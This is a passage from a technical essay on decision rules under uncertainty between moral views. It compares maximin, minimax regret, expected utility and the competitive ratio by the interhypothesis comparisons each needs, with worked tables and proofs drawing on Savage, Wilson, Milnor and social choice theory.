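The theorem also covers some options that are not Pareto-optimal, because an option can tie with one that is better on a single objective and equal on the rest. In 1983, Steuer and Choo proposed correcting this by adding a small multiple of the sum of the shortfalls to the largest shortfall. *Augmenting Bi-objective Branch and Bound by Scalarization-Based Information* (2023) reports that every option that minimises the corrected distance is Pareto-optimal.

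Steuer and Choo treated the freedom to reach so many options as an advantage. Their procedure, as Ceyhan describes it, uses different weights to generate a sample of Pareto-optimal options, asks a person to pick a favourite, then narrows the range of weights around that choice and repeats. The person's answers supply the missing comparison between objectives. An agent that is unsure which value hypothesis is correct cannot pick a favourite so easily, because a different option would be best under each hypothesis.

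The free-scaling result concerns one choice at a time. If an agent keeps the same scaling factors throughout, its choices must be consistent with one another. Brafman and Tennenholtz, in *An Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria*, study an agent that chooses from a fixed menu while the set of states it considers possible changes with its information. Their central condition is closure under unions: if the agent picks the same action when the set of possible states is U and when it is W, it also picks that action when the set is the union of U and W.

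Applied to value hypotheses, this means that an agent which picks B when unsure between hypotheses 1 and 2, and also when unsure between 2 and 3, must pick B when unsure among all three. Apart from ties, minimax regret satisfies this condition for any fixed scaling factors, because an option's largest regret over all three hypotheses is the larger of its maximum regrets over the two pairs. So the rule constrains how an agent's choices fit together even if the factors are arbitrary, but this doesn't help an agent facing its first choice.

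### Savage's group minimax rule

Savage's group minimax rule is the version of minimax regret with one column for each juror. All the jurors share one utility function, which sets the units for their regrets. Each juror's regrets are shortfalls in expected utility, calculated with that juror's own probabilities.

Suppose that convicting an innocent defendant loses 4 units of utility and acquitting a guilty one loses 1. One juror thinks the defendant is 90% likely to be guilty, and another thinks 50%. By the first juror's estimate, convicting has an expected loss of 0.4 and acquitting 0.9, so acquitting is worse by 0.5. By the second juror's estimate, convicting has an expected loss of 2 and acquitting 0.5, so convicting is worse by 1.5. The group acquits because 0.5 is the smaller of these two differences.

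If we multiplied the first juror's utilities by 4, an acquittal would fall short by 2 for that juror and the group would convict. But the jurors share a utility function, so we can't rescale one juror's utilities alone. If they disagreed about how bad a wrongful conviction is, they would not share a utility function, and the rule would need some other way to compare their losses.

### Euros and cents

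Units also cause trouble in software that recommends options to a user. *On the Variation of Max Regret* (Wilson, 2023) describes a setting where each option has a score on several objectives and the user's utility is a weighted sum of those scores. The weights are unknown, so the software considers all non-negative weights that add up to 1 and fit the user's earlier answers, and it can apply minimax regret over them.

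In Wilson's example, a company is choosing between versions of a product, each scored first on reputation and then on profit per unit sold, in euros. The user says that an option scoring (20, 2) is at least as good as one scoring (24, 1). The weight on profit must therefore be at least four times the weight on reputation, so the possible weights run from (0, 1) to (1/5, 4/5). Regret is largest at one of these two extremes, so we can treat them as the hypotheses.

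The company has two options, α with scores of (20, 2) and β with scores of (44, 1). If only profit matters, α is better by 1. Under the weights (1/5, 4/5), β has a utility of 9.6 and α has 5.6, so β is better by 4. The largest regret is 4 for α and 1 for β, and the software recommends β.

With profits in cents, the scores become (20, 200) and (44, 100). The user's earlier answer, also converted to cents, requires the weight on profit to be at least 1/25 of the weight on reputation, so the extremes are (0, 1) and (25/26, 1/26). The largest regret is about 19 for α and 100 for β, so the software recommends α, even though neither the products nor the user has changed.

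This happens because changing the unit of one objective scales the utilities by different amounts under different hypotheses. Wilson proves that such a change divides the regret under each extreme set of weights by a number that depends on those weights. Here, changing euros to cents multiplies every utility by 100 under the first hypothesis but only by about 4.8 under the second.

Requiring the weights to add up to 1 fixes how the units of the candidate utility functions compare, because it makes one extra point on every objective worth exactly 1 under every hypothesis. When profit is measured in euros, the software therefore treats one point of reputation plus one euro of profit as an equally large gain under every hypothesis. Switching to cents replaces the euro in that assumption with a cent, though the user never stated either version.

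The recommendation switches from β to α when the unit of money falls below 1/16 of a euro, or 6.25 cents. With a unit of a hundredth of a cent, the largest regrets are 10,000 for β and about 20 for α, and the ratio of β's to α's grows without limit as the unit shrinks further. Larger units don't have the opposite effect in this example, since α's largest regret always stays below five times β's. The two hypotheses share the same objectives, so their scales cannot be changed independently.

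According to Wilson, the ratio can grow without limit if and only if some extreme set of weights meets two conditions. β is not best under that set, and α is best under every extreme set that gives zero weight to at least the same objectives. Here the weights (0, 1) meet both conditions because they favour α and are the only extreme set that gives reputation zero weight.

The problem shrinks as the user answers more questions. If the answers have narrowed every weight to a range whose top is at most 10% above its bottom, no change of units can alter the ratio between two options' largest regrets by more than 10%. The choice of units therefore has little effect when the hypotheses nearly agree, but the moral views that make the carbon tax hard to judge differ widely.

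Wilson mentions standard ways of setting the units, such as giving every objective the same gap between its highest and lowest score, or the same standard deviation. These methods can give different answers, and someone must still choose which data to use and which outliers to drop. Wilson concludes that "the foundations of max regret are weaker than might have been assumed" and recommends testing a range of reasonable units. In the running example, an agent that is confident the factor on hypothesis 2 should be between 2/3 and 3/2 can choose B without settling on an exact value. *Scale-Invariant Variations of Max Regret* (Wilson, 2024) instead changes the rule, dividing each regret by a range of utility values so that the units cancel.

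### The competitive ratio

Another rule is immune to scaling but not to shifts, so it is the mirror image of minimax regret. For each hypothesis, divide the utility of x by the best utility available:

uᵢ(x) / max uᵢ(y).

The competitive ratio is an option's utility under a hypothesis divided by the best utility any option achieves under that hypothesis. The rule picks the option whose smallest ratio across the hypotheses is largest. A factor aᵢ multiplies both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The rule requires the best utility under each hypothesis to be positive. Some authors call the same rule minimax relative regret, because one minus the ratio is the regret as a share of the best utility.

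| | Ratio under hypothesis 1 | Ratio under hypothesis 2 | Smallest ratio | Ratio under hypothesis 2 after adding 20 | Smallest ratio after adding 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

The rule picks B from the original numbers, and multiplying either column by 10 or 0.1 makes no difference. Adding 20 to every utility under hypothesis 2 changes the choice to A. Adding any number above 11 has the same effect, because it brings all the ratios under hypothesis 2 so close to 1 that the ratios under hypothesis 1 determine the choice. Adding 5 to every utility under hypothesis 1 instead changes the choice to C.

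Taking logarithms makes the symmetry exact when all utilities are positive. The logarithm of the ratio is log uᵢ(x) minus the highest log uᵢ(y), which is the negative of x's regret in log utility. The competitive ratio is therefore minimax regret applied to log utilities, and multiplying a utility by aᵢ only adds log aᵢ to its logarithm. Wilson notes the same contrast between regret and relative regret in *Two Families of Scale-Invariant Regret, and their Monotonicity Properties*.

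Computer scientists use the competitive ratio as their main measure for online algorithms, which must act before seeing all of their input. Terlizzese, in *Relative Minimax*, calls it "appealingly unit free" and derives it from axioms. *Is It Rational to Be Competitive?* also characterises it by axioms and compares it with other rules for choosing without probabilities. *Robust Analysis of Auction Equilibria* argues that worst-case results in absolute terms mostly reflect environments where even the best possible performance is bad, while a ratio requires good performance wherever it is possible. This argument for ratios recalls Savage's complaint about maximin.

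Weber (2025), in *Relatively Robust Multicriteria Decisions*, applies the rule to choices with several criteria, such as a fund manager's choice between portfolios that differ in profit and carbon footprint. Weber wants the choice to stay the same if someone multiplies all the values of one criterion by 10. The rule also guarantees that if x's smallest ratio is ρ, then x's weighted sum is at least ρ times the highest weighted sum of any option, for any non-negative weights that are not all zero. This is because uᵢ(x) is at least ρ times the best utility under each hypothesis, so x's weighted sum is at least ρ times the weighted sum of those best utilities, which no option's weighted sum can exceed. In the running example, B achieves at least 44% of the highest expected utility, whatever probabilities we assign to the two hypotheses.

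That percentage depends on where the zeros are. Weber's method requires non-negative criteria, which Weber treats as no real restriction because we can always add a constant to a criterion. Adding constants leaves the best option unchanged for any fixed weights, but it changes the ratios and can change which option has the highest minimum ratio, as adding 20 to hypothesis 2 did.

The competitive ratio therefore best suits quantities with a meaningful zero, such as money or running time. Some moral views may have a natural zero too, such as a world that contains nothing of value. Even then, the rule counts value that the choice cannot affect, as maximin does. Suppose that, under hypothesis 2, ancient forests that no carbon tax would affect contain 1,000 units of value. The ratios under hypothesis 2 are then all above 0.99, and the rule picks A, although C is better than A by 8 under hypothesis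 2 and worse by 8 under hypothesis 1. A defender of the rule can reply that 8 out of 1,009 is a small proportion to lose.

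## Exactly which comparisons between hypotheses does each rule need?

If transforming the utility functions changes a rule's choice on even one menu, the rule depends on some comparison that the transformation alters. To find out how much information the rule needs in total, we have to identify every transformation that never changes its choices on any menu. The rule needs exactly the information that all these transformations preserve.

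We begin with sure options, without lotteries. A hypothesis may then provide only a ranking of the options, and any strictly increasing function of its utilities gives the same ranking. We therefore replace each uᵢ(x) with fᵢ(uᵢ(x)), where each fᵢ is strictly increasing. Examples include cubing, and scaling by a positive number followed by a shift. We want to find which lists f₁, …, fₙ leave a rule's choice the same on every menu, including ties. The proofs below assume that any utility can occur under any hypothesis, so every table of numbers is a possible menu.

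### Maximin and the shared ranking

Maximin survives a list of increasing functions if and only if they are all the same function.

Applying the same strictly increasing function f to every candidate utility function doesn't change which option maximin chooses. Because f keeps numbers in order, each option's lowest utility m becomes f(m), and the options' lowest utilities stay in the same order.

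For the converse, take two hypotheses and suppose that the functions differ somewhere, with f₁(t) below f₂(t). Choose any M above t and compare the options (t, M) and (M, t), where the first number is the utility under hypothesis 1. Both have a lowest utility of t, so they tie. After the change they become

(f₁(t), f₂(M)) and (f₁(M), f₂(t)).

The lowest utility of the first option is now f₁(t). Both utilities of the second option are higher, since f₁(M) > f₁(t) and f₂(t) > f₁(t). Maximin therefore no longer ties the two options and picks only the second.

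With more than two hypotheses, let i be one for which fᵢ(t) is lowest and j one for which fⱼ(t) is higher. Suppose one option has utility t under i, the other has utility t under j, and all their other utilities are M. The tie then breaks by the same argument.

The change can also reverse a strict preference. Maximin prefers (3.5, 10) to (10, 3). If we add 1 to every utility under hypothesis 2, the options become (3.5, 11) and (10, 4), and maximin prefers the second.

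Applying the same increasing function everywhere preserves the order of all the numbers in the table, across columns as well as within them. Maximin therefore needs one ranking that covers every option under every hypothesis, but no information about distances. In the running example, this shared ranking is

A under 1, C under 2, B under 1, B under 2, C under 1, A under 2,

from best to worst. Each hypothesis supplies only its own ranking of the three options, and there are 20 ways to merge the two rankings without ties. Maximin picks B in 12 of them, and A and C in 4 each. It picks A if A under hypothesis 2 is better than B under hypothesis 1. It picks C if C under hypothesis 1 is better than B under hypothesis 2. Otherwise it picks B, so two level comparisons settle the choice on this menu.

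### Minimax regret and the shared unit

Minimax regret survives a list of increasing functions if and only if each has the form

fᵢ(t) = at + bᵢ,

with the same positive a for every hypothesis. It survives these changes because the bᵢ cancel and a multiplies every regret.

To prove that it survives no others, consider a menu with only the options (s + d, t) and (s, t + d), where d is positive. Each option is better by d under one hypothesis and worse by d under the other, so both have a largest regret of d. After the change, the tie remains only if

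f₁(s + d) − f₁(s) = f₂(t + d) − f₂(t).

This must hold for all s and t. The left side does not contain t and the right side does not contain s, so both depend only on d. We write g(d) for their common value.

Raising a utility by d and then by e has the same effect as raising it by d + e at once, so g(d + e) = g(d) + g(e). It follows that g(2) = 2g(1), g(½) = ½g(1), and in general g(q) = q·g(1) for every positive fraction q. Because g is increasing and there are fractions arbitrarily close to every number, g(d) = ad for every positive d, with a = g(1). Each fᵢ therefore rises by ad whenever its input rises by d, so it is a straight line with slope a. With more than two hypotheses, we can give the two options equal utilities under all but two of them and repeat the argument for each pair.

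Minimax regret requires comparing the sizes of gains under different hypotheses. It doesn't require comparing utility levels across hypotheses, but utility differences must be measurable, even if every option has a certain outcome.

Neither rule's requirement contains the other's. Cubing every utility in the running example preserves the shared ranking but not the sizes of the gains.

| | Hypothesis 1, cubed | Hypothesis 2, cubed | Lowest utility | Largest regret |
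|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 728 |
| B | 216 | 64 | 64 | 784 |
| C | 8 | 729 | 8 | 992 |

Maximin still picks B, but minimax regret now picks A. Adding 10 to the utilities under hypothesis 2 alone changes maximin's choice but not minimax regret's. An agent can therefore use maximin if it can compare utility levels across hypotheses, and minimax regret if it can compare gains. If it can make only one of these comparisons, it can use only the corresponding rule.

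### Lotteries, and how many numbers the agent must supply

When the options include lotteries, maximin needs more information than the order of the utilities. A fair coin between A and C has expected utilities of 6 and 5. Suppose a sure option D has a utility of 5.5 under both hypotheses. Maximin prefers D to the coin, because 5.5 is higher than 5. Cubing the utilities of A, C and D preserves their order, but D then has about 166 under both hypotheses, while the coin has expected utilities of 504 and 365, so maximin prefers the coin.

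When each outcome has the same utility under every hypothesis, maximin ranks lotteries over the outcomes by expected utility. Applying a common function f to the utilities keeps that ranking only if the new utilities represent the same preferences between lotteries, which by Denti's proof requires f(t) = at + b, with a positive. With lotteries, maximin's rankings therefore stay the same under exactly the positive affine transformations that are the same for every hypothesis. Minimax regret's rankings stay the same under all of these and also when each hypothesis's utilities are shifted separately. So with lotteries, maximin needs every comparison that minimax regret needs, plus comparisons of utility levels.

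Each of the n utility functions has an arbitrary unit and zero, which makes 2n arbitrary numbers. Maximin's choice stays the same if every function is rescaled by the same a and shifted by the same b, so the agent must supply the other 2(n − 1) numbers. Minimax regret's choice stays the same even if each function is shifted by a different bᵢ, as long as all are rescaled by the same a, so the agent must supply only n − 1. With ten hypotheses, maximin needs 18 numbers and minimax regret needs 9.

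Suppose that hypothesis 2 originally gave A, B and C utilities of 20, 50 and 100 on its own scale. For minimax regret, one unit comparison is enough to relate this scale to that of hypothesis 1. The agent could judge that moving from A to C under hypothesis 2 gains as much as moving from C to A under hypothesis 1. The first gain is 80 points and the second is 8, so we divide the utilities under hypothesis 2 by 10. The regrets under that hypothesis are then 8, 5 and 0, as in the original table.

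Maximin needs two level comparisons. The agent could judge that B under hypothesis 2 is exactly as good as a lottery under hypothesis 1 that gives A with probability 1/4 and C otherwise. That lottery has a utility of 4, so 50 on hypothesis 2's scale matches 4 on hypothesis 1's. If the agent also judges that C under hypothesis 2 is as good as a lottery under hypothesis 1 that gives A with probability 7/8 and C otherwise, then 100 matches 9. Only one straight line passes through both points, and it matches A's 20 under hypothesis 2 with 1 on hypothesis 1's scale. Two comparisons at different levels between the same pair of hypotheses therefore also fix how their units compare.

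These counts apply to an agent that wants a definite answer on every menu. For a single menu, as in the running example, rough comparisons can be enough.

### The categories of social choice theory

Economists have studied the same problem with people in place of hypotheses. In social choice theory, a planner ranks social arrangements that are better for some people and worse for others. Kenneth Arrow let the planner use only each person's ranking and proved that no method of combining the rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions. In 1970 Amartya Sen extended the framework to utility functions. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, explains how Sen expressed each assumption about comparability as a set of changes to the utility functions that must leave the planner's ranking unchanged.

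d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, define six such conditions. Their later survey, *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (2002), adds the statements that remain meaningful under five of them. The table gives those five, with value hypotheses in place of people.

| Category | Changes that leave the choice the same | What the agent can compare | Which rule can use it |
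|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal non-comparability | A separate increasing function for each hypothesis | Two options under the same hypothesis | Neither |
| Cardinal non-comparability | A separate scaling and shift for each | Two gains under the same hypothesis | Neither |
| Ordinal level comparability | The same increasing function for all | Levels across hypotheses | Maximin, for sure options |
| Cardinal unit comparability | The same scaling for all, with separate shifts | Gains across hypotheses | Minimax regret |
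| Full comparability | The same scaling and shift for all | Levels and gains across hypotheses | Both, with or without lotteries |

Sen showed that Arrow's impossibility result still holds when we move from the first category to the second. d'Aspremont and Gevers use the categories and an independence axiom, which minimax regret violates, to characterise the utilitarian sum and a refinement of maximin.

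Their sixth condition is equivalent to cardinal non-comparability. It allows a common shift and separate scalings, the reverse of unit comparability, but they prove that a rule which survives these changes on every menu also survives separate shifts. Suppose we add 1 to every utility, double the utilities under hypothesis 2, subtract 2 from every utility, and then halve those under hypothesis 2. The utilities under hypothesis 2 return to their original values, while those under hypothesis 1 end up 1 lower. Common shifts and separate scalings can therefore combine to shift the utilities under one hypothesis alone.

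D'Aspremont and Gevers doubt that needing only part of full comparability has any practical advantage. They argue that once a planner can compare people at all, differences in how hard the information is to gather are "illusory", and full comparability is the only natural assumption. In their survey, they are more sympathetic to unit comparability and recommend it to someone who wants to concede as little as possible about comparisons between people.

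For moral views, I think the smaller requirement matters. An option's level under a moral view includes everything of value in the world, much of which the choice can't affect. An agent might be able to compare the gains from a carbon tax under two moral views with no idea how to compare the two totals.

The proofs above establish which comparisons a rule uses, but a comparison can be meaningful even if the rule doesn't use it. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, cites Isaac Levi's warning against inferring from a rule's invariance that anyone who uses the rule must hold the matching view about comparability. For example, someone can believe that levels are comparable and still choose by minimax regret because they think levels shouldn't affect the choice.

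Even full comparability excludes some rules that a cautious agent might want. Roberts points out that if a rule treats an option with utilities (8, 14) as exactly as good as one with (10, 10), it must also treat (9, 12) and (6, 18) as exactly as good as (10, 10). This is because scaling and shifting both utility functions in the same way can turn (8, 14) into either of those options while leaving (10, 10) unchanged. So the rule can't become more averse to a spread of utilities as the spread grows.

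A rule that relies only on full comparability can't respond to absolute thresholds. In *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, Morreau and Weymark (2016) imagine a planner choosing between welfare levels of (40, 70) and (50, 50) for two people. The planner might prefer the first option for its higher total. If everyone's welfare really fell by half, the options would be (20, 35) and (25, 25), and the planner might prefer the second because someone was now below a threshold of hardship. Full comparability forbids this switch, since doubling the unit would produce the same numbers with no change in welfare. An agent that wants to use maximin only when a disaster is possible, and another rule otherwise, therefore needs a meaningful threshold for disaster as well as full comparability.

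### Does maximin need only an ordinal scale?

Introductions to decision theory often state that maximin requires only an ordinal scale, which ranks outcomes, while minimax regret requires an interval scale. This is correct when the agent is unsure about facts and has a single utility function, because any change to that function applies in every state.

In Bonanno's table of three actions and three states, utility equals the dollars received. If utility is instead the square root of the dollars, the lowest utilities of the three actions are 1.41, 1 and 2, and maximin still picks action 3. The largest regrets change from 20, 9 and 12 to 2.31, 2.16 and 1.23, so minimax regret switches from action 2 to action 3.

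*Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (Maskin, 1979) derives maximin without interval-scale utility. Maskin finds it odd for a theory that rejects probabilities to start from axioms about lotteries, and replaces those axioms with a ranking of outcomes in which there is always another outcome between any two of different rank. Maximin is then the only rule that satisfies an adapted list of Milnor's axioms. Column linearity has no intuitive meaning in this setting because the size of a utility difference has no meaning.

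With several value hypotheses, the textbook statement holds only if the hypotheses share one ordinal scale. In the running example, hypothesis 2 gives A, B and C utilities of 1, 4 and 9. If that hypothesis only ranks the options, 7, 8 and 9 represent it just as well. The lowest utilities are then 7, 6 and 2, and maximin picks A instead of B. Each column still ranks the options correctly, but the change has altered how utilities in one column rank against those in the other. In Maskin's theorem, a single ranking of outcomes covers all the states, which provides the shared scale.

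### When the utility ranges do not overlap

A shared scale is not always enough to justify a worst-case rule. Puppe and Schlag show this for unknown facts with two acts.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Lowest utility | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Act 2 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

Maximin picks act 2 and minimax regret picks act 1. Suppose only 0 and 1 are possible in state 1, and only 10, 20 and 25 in state 2. Then every possible outcome in state 1 is worse than every possible outcome in state 2.

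Milnor's axioms for maximin include symmetry, which requires that relabeling the states make no difference. It is the only axiom on the list that compares outcomes in different states. For example, symmetry makes the acts (10, 25) and (25, 10) equally good because swapping the labels turns one into the other. But the swap requires both 10 and 25 to be possible in both states. If the states' ranges don't overlap, symmetry can't compare outcomes in the good state with outcomes in the bad one.

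As a result, a different rule also satisfies all of Milnor's axioms, even though the axioms seemed to require attention to the worst state. This rule ignores the bad states whenever there are good ones and applies maximin to the good states alone. In the table it picks act 1, because 20 is more than 10.

The problem also arises for minimax regret, even though the rule compares differences within each state. Its axioms allow an agent to apply it to the good states alone or to the bad states alone. Puppe and Schlag find the same for maximin joy. When minimax regret is applied to every state in the table, state 2 affects the choice. If act 2 gave 19.5 there instead of 10, its largest regret would be 0.5 and the rule would pick it.

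All three characterisations hold again if the ranges overlap, meaning that for any two states, the best possible outcome in one is strictly better than the worst possible outcome in the other. In the proof for maximin, Puppe and Schlag mix every act with a lottery that is equally good in all states. This compresses all the utilities into the shared range, so that symmetry applies, and the axiom of C-independence ensures that the choice doesn't change.

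A single value shared between states is not enough to determine the ranking. For example, if the only possible values are 0 and 1 in state 1, and 1 and 20 in state 2, the axioms permit either ranking of (0, 20) and (1, 1).

Ranges can differ and still overlap. In Puppe and Schlag's example, a firm does not know its rival's price. The firm can make a profit if the rival charges more than the firm's cost per unit, but not otherwise. Small losses are possible whatever the rival charges, so the ranges overlap and the axioms apply.

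The exactness proof for maximin also depends on overlap between the two utility ranges, because it uses the utilities t and M under both hypotheses. If everything under hypothesis 1 is worse than everything under hypothesis 2, maximin needs only that one fact and then follows the ranking under hypothesis 1. Minimax regret still needs a unit comparison in that case. Its proof never compares s with t, so it works without overlap as long as both ranges are intervals, which makes equal gains available under both hypotheses.

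In the version of the carbon tax example where hypothesis 2 includes a vast amount of suffering that no tax would affect, the utilities run from 2 to 10 under hypothesis 1 and from −999 to −991 under hypothesis 2, so maximin follows hypothesis 2 alone. If no other utilities were possible, the axioms would equally permit an agent to ignore hypothesis 2 and follow hypothesis 1. A defender of maximin can reply that a moral view also evaluates imaginary outcomes, including wonderful and terrible ones, so the full ranges probably overlap. But this reply relies on comparing utility levels far outside the actual menu.

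### Expected utility needs the same comparisons as minimax regret

Suppose the agent does have probabilities p₁, …, pₙ for the hypotheses, all above zero, and maximises the weighted sum p₁u₁(x) + … + pₙuₙ(x). Separate shifts add the same total, p₁b₁ + … + pₙbₙ, to every option's sum, so they don't affect the choice. A common scaling multiplies every sum by a, which doesn't affect the choice either.

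The proof for minimax regret needs only a small change to show that expected utility survives nothing else. Compare (s + d/p₁, t) with (s, t + d/p₂). These options have the same expected utility, since each gains d over (s, t). The tie survives only if

p₁[f₁(s + d/p₁) − f₁(s)] = p₂[f₂(t + d/p₂) − f₂(t)].

Again both sides depend only on d, and the same steps as before give fᵢ(t) = at + bᵢ. Maximising expected utility therefore requires the same n − 1 comparisons between hypotheses as minimax regret. An agent that uses minimax regret to avoid assigning probabilities still needs to compare units.

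In the running example, suppose hypothesis 1 has a probability of 60%. The expected utilities of A, B and C are 6.4, 5.2 and 4.8, so the agent picks A. If we multiply the utilities under hypothesis 2 by 10, they become 10, 19.6 and 37.2, and the agent picks C. Keeping the original utilities and raising the probability of hypothesis 2 from 40% to about 87% would produce the same ranking. The ranking depends only on the product of each hypothesis's probability and scaling factor, so a probability doesn't determine how much influence a hypothesis has until we fix the unit of its utilities.

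The next table shows which changes leave each rule's choices the same on every menu. The last column gives how many of the 2n arbitrary numbers the agent must supply if the options include lotteries. For the competitive ratio, all utilities must be positive before and after the change.

| Rule | Same increasing function for all | Same scaling and shift for all | Separate shifts | Separate scalings | Numbers to supply |
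|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Yes, for sure options | Yes | No | No | 2(n − 1) |
| Hurwicz rule, weight 1/4 on the highest utility | No | Yes | No | No | 2(n − 1) |
| Minimax regret | No | Yes | Yes | No | n − 1 |
| Maximin joy | No | Yes | Yes | No | n − 1 |
| Expected utility | No | Yes | Yes | No | n − 1 |
| Competitive ratio | No | No | No | Yes | n |

The competitive ratio rule can change its choice even when every hypothesis receives the same shift. In a menu with the options (10, 90) and (8, 100), the smallest ratios are 0.9 and 0.8, so the rule picks the first. If we add 100 to every utility, the smallest ratios become 0.95 and about 0.98, and the rule picks the second.

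The rule needs no unit comparisons, but the agent must supply a zero point for every hypothesis, including the one it takes as the standard. That makes n numbers, one more than minimax regret needs. d'Aspremont and Gevers observe that fixed zero points still carry some comparable information, for example if zero marks each person's worst possible outcome, even if that outcome differs between people.

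## Why does ignoring zero points make the choice depend on the menu?

Minimax regret needs half as many numbers from the agent as maximin does, because it ignores zero points. But its ranking of two options can depend on a third option that it doesn't choose. Suppose the government in the running example thinks of another plan, E, such as an immediate ban on oil and coal. E has a utility of −5 under hypothesis 1 and 20 under hypothesis 2.

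| | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Lowest utility | Largest regret without E | Largest regret with E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 19 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 16 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 2 | 8 | 11 |
| E | −5 | 20 | −5 | | 15 |

Adding E to the menu doesn't change maximin's choice of B, but it changes minimax regret's choice from B to C. Minimax regret doesn't pick E itself, which falls 15 short of A under hypothesis 1. But E raises the best utility under hypothesis 2 from 9 to 20, which adds 11 to the regret of A, B and C under that hypothesis. B's regret rises from 5 to 16, and C's from 0 to 11.

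The choice of B from the original menu already depended on both A and C being available. If A and B are the only options, A's largest regret is 3 and B's is 4, so minimax regret picks A. If B and C are the only options, B's largest regret is 5 and C's is 4, so it picks C.

Someone who can add options to the menu can make minimax regret select any Pareto-optimal option x. For each hypothesis i, they add an option with a utility of uᵢ(x) + K under i and an extremely low utility under all the others. If K is large enough, each added option is the best one under its own hypothesis, so x has a regret of exactly K under every hypothesis. Because x is Pareto-optimal, any other original option is either as good as x under every hypothesis or worse under at least one, where its regret is above K. The added options have much larger regrets under the other hypotheses, so the rule picks x.

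The argument restates the earlier proof about maximin and free zero points. Minimax regret sets each utility function's zero at that function's best available option, so adding options can move the zeros. Adding one option is often enough to change the choice. In the running example, adding an option with utilities of 15 and −5 makes the rule pick A.

### Chernoff's objection and Savage's reply

Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* reports Chernoff's objection that it is absurd to recommend one act as the best of a set and then recommend a different act from that set when more acts become available. Savage compares this to telling a butcher that, since there are geese, you will take a duck instead of a chicken. Savage also shows that such reversals typically occur for whole ranges of utilities. In the running example, adding E moves the choice from B to C whenever E's utility is above 12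 under hypothesis 2 and low enough under hypothesis 1 for the rule to reject E.

Savage accepts that minimax regret does not select the best act, but says he knows of nobody who claims it does. He defends it only as a rule of thumb for cases where the concept of "best" is impractical. A consistent concept of the best act requires a single ordering of all acts. Under the sure-thing principle, if two acts are equally good in some state, their ranking must not depend on how good they are in that state. Savage says that an ordering that also satisfies this principle practically defines the agent's probabilities.

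Maximin orders all acts consistently but violates the sure-thing principle. If we add a third hypothesis under which A and B both have a utility of 10, maximin still ranks B above A. But if both have a utility of 0 under that hypothesis, they tie. Savage therefore calls an ordering like maximin's "absurd as an expression of preference", so in his view Chernoff's objection gives no reason to return to maximin.

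Savage finds the reversal natural when a group uses the rule. For example, a banquet committee about to agree on chicken might learn that goose is available and compromise on duck. Members who love goose would now give up more by accepting chicken, and duck may be closer to what they want.

An agent that is unsure between moral views resembles this committee only if it thinks it should compromise fairly between them. If it just wants to do what is right and doesn't know which view is correct, it has nobody to compromise with, so Chernoff's objection has more force.

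### Why ranking each pair separately leads to cycles

An agent could try to avoid menu dependence by ranking each pair of options without looking at the rest of the menu. If the ranking must also stay the same when each utility function is shifted separately, it can depend only on differences in utility. This is because subtracting uᵢ(y) from every utility under each hypothesis i leaves option y with a utility of 0 and option x with uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y).

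A worst-case rule could use these differences to rank x above y when x's largest gain over y, under any hypothesis, exceeds its largest loss. This is minimax regret on a menu of two options. With two hypotheses, it ranks options by the sum of their utilities. In the running example the sums are 11 for A, 10 for B and 11 for C, so B loses to either of the others in a pairwise choice. With three hypotheses, the ranking can be cyclic, with x above y, y above z and z above x.

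| | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Q | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| R | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| P minus Q | −1 | −2 | 3 |
| Q minus R | −2 | 3 | −1 |
| R minus P | 3 | −1 | −2 |

P beats Q because it is better by 3 under hypothesis 3 and never worse by more than 2. Q beats R and R beats P by the same margins, so no option is best under the pairwise rule.

When all three options are on the menu, the highest utility in each column is 3, and minimax regret measures every option from there. Each option's largest regret is 3, so they tie. Measuring all the options from the same point gives each a single score, and a ranking by score can't form a cycle. But that point consists of the best available utility under each hypothesis, so it can move when the menu changes.

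If a rule uses the differences and treats all hypotheses alike, it can avoid both the cycle and dependence on the menu only by adding up the utilities. Suppose that x and y have the same total, so the n differences between them sum to zero, and that the rule ranks x above y. Rotating the row of differences one place at a time gives n rows, like the last three rows of the table. Since the hypotheses' labels don't matter, each row must describe an improvement. Every column contains each difference once, so if an agent makes all n changes one after another, the changes under each hypothesis sum to zero. The agent ends where it started after n improvements, which is a cycle, so x and y must tie.

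If x's total is higher than y's by s, then an option z that is better than y by s/n under each of the n hypotheses has the same total as x and therefore ties with it. Since z is better than y under every hypothesis, z ranks above y, and so must x. A ranking that ignores zero points, treats hypotheses alike and never depends on a third option must therefore order options by their equal-weight sum, which gives no extra weight to the worst case.

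### Milnor's axioms

This is essentially a theorem of Milnor's, who compared rules for making decisions when the facts are unknown. He called invariance under separate shifts "column linearity" and independence from added options "row adjunction". As TU Delft's lecture slides define it, row adjunction means that if a method picks X and we add a new option Z, the method may switch to Z but not to any other option.

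Laplace's rule, the equal-weight sum, is the only rule that meets Maskin's conditions. If a rule picks an option from a menu, it must still pick that option from any smaller menu that contains it. If it picks two options together from a menu, adding further options must not eliminate just one of them. These two conditions make all the rule's choices follow from a single ordering. The rule must also reject any option that another beats in every state, ignore how the states and options are labelled, and satisfy column linearity.

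Chernoff proved a version with a weaker requirement about added options. The rule may drop an option it picked before only if it picks at least one of the new options. Chernoff also required the rule to pick only Pareto-optimal options, and to accept an even mixture of any two options it picks. Minimax regret violates even the weaker requirement, because adding E makes it switch from B to C, though it doesn't pick E.

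Another of Milnor's axioms, column duplication, requires that listing the same state twice make no difference. The equal-weight sum violates it. If we list hypothesis 2 twice in the running example, the totals for A, B and C change from 11, 10 and 11 to 12, 14 and 20, so C, which had tied with A, now wins. Maximin and minimax regret are unaffected, since copying a column changes neither the lowest utility in a row nor the largest regret.

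| | Column linearity | Row adjunction | Column duplication |
|---|---|---|---|
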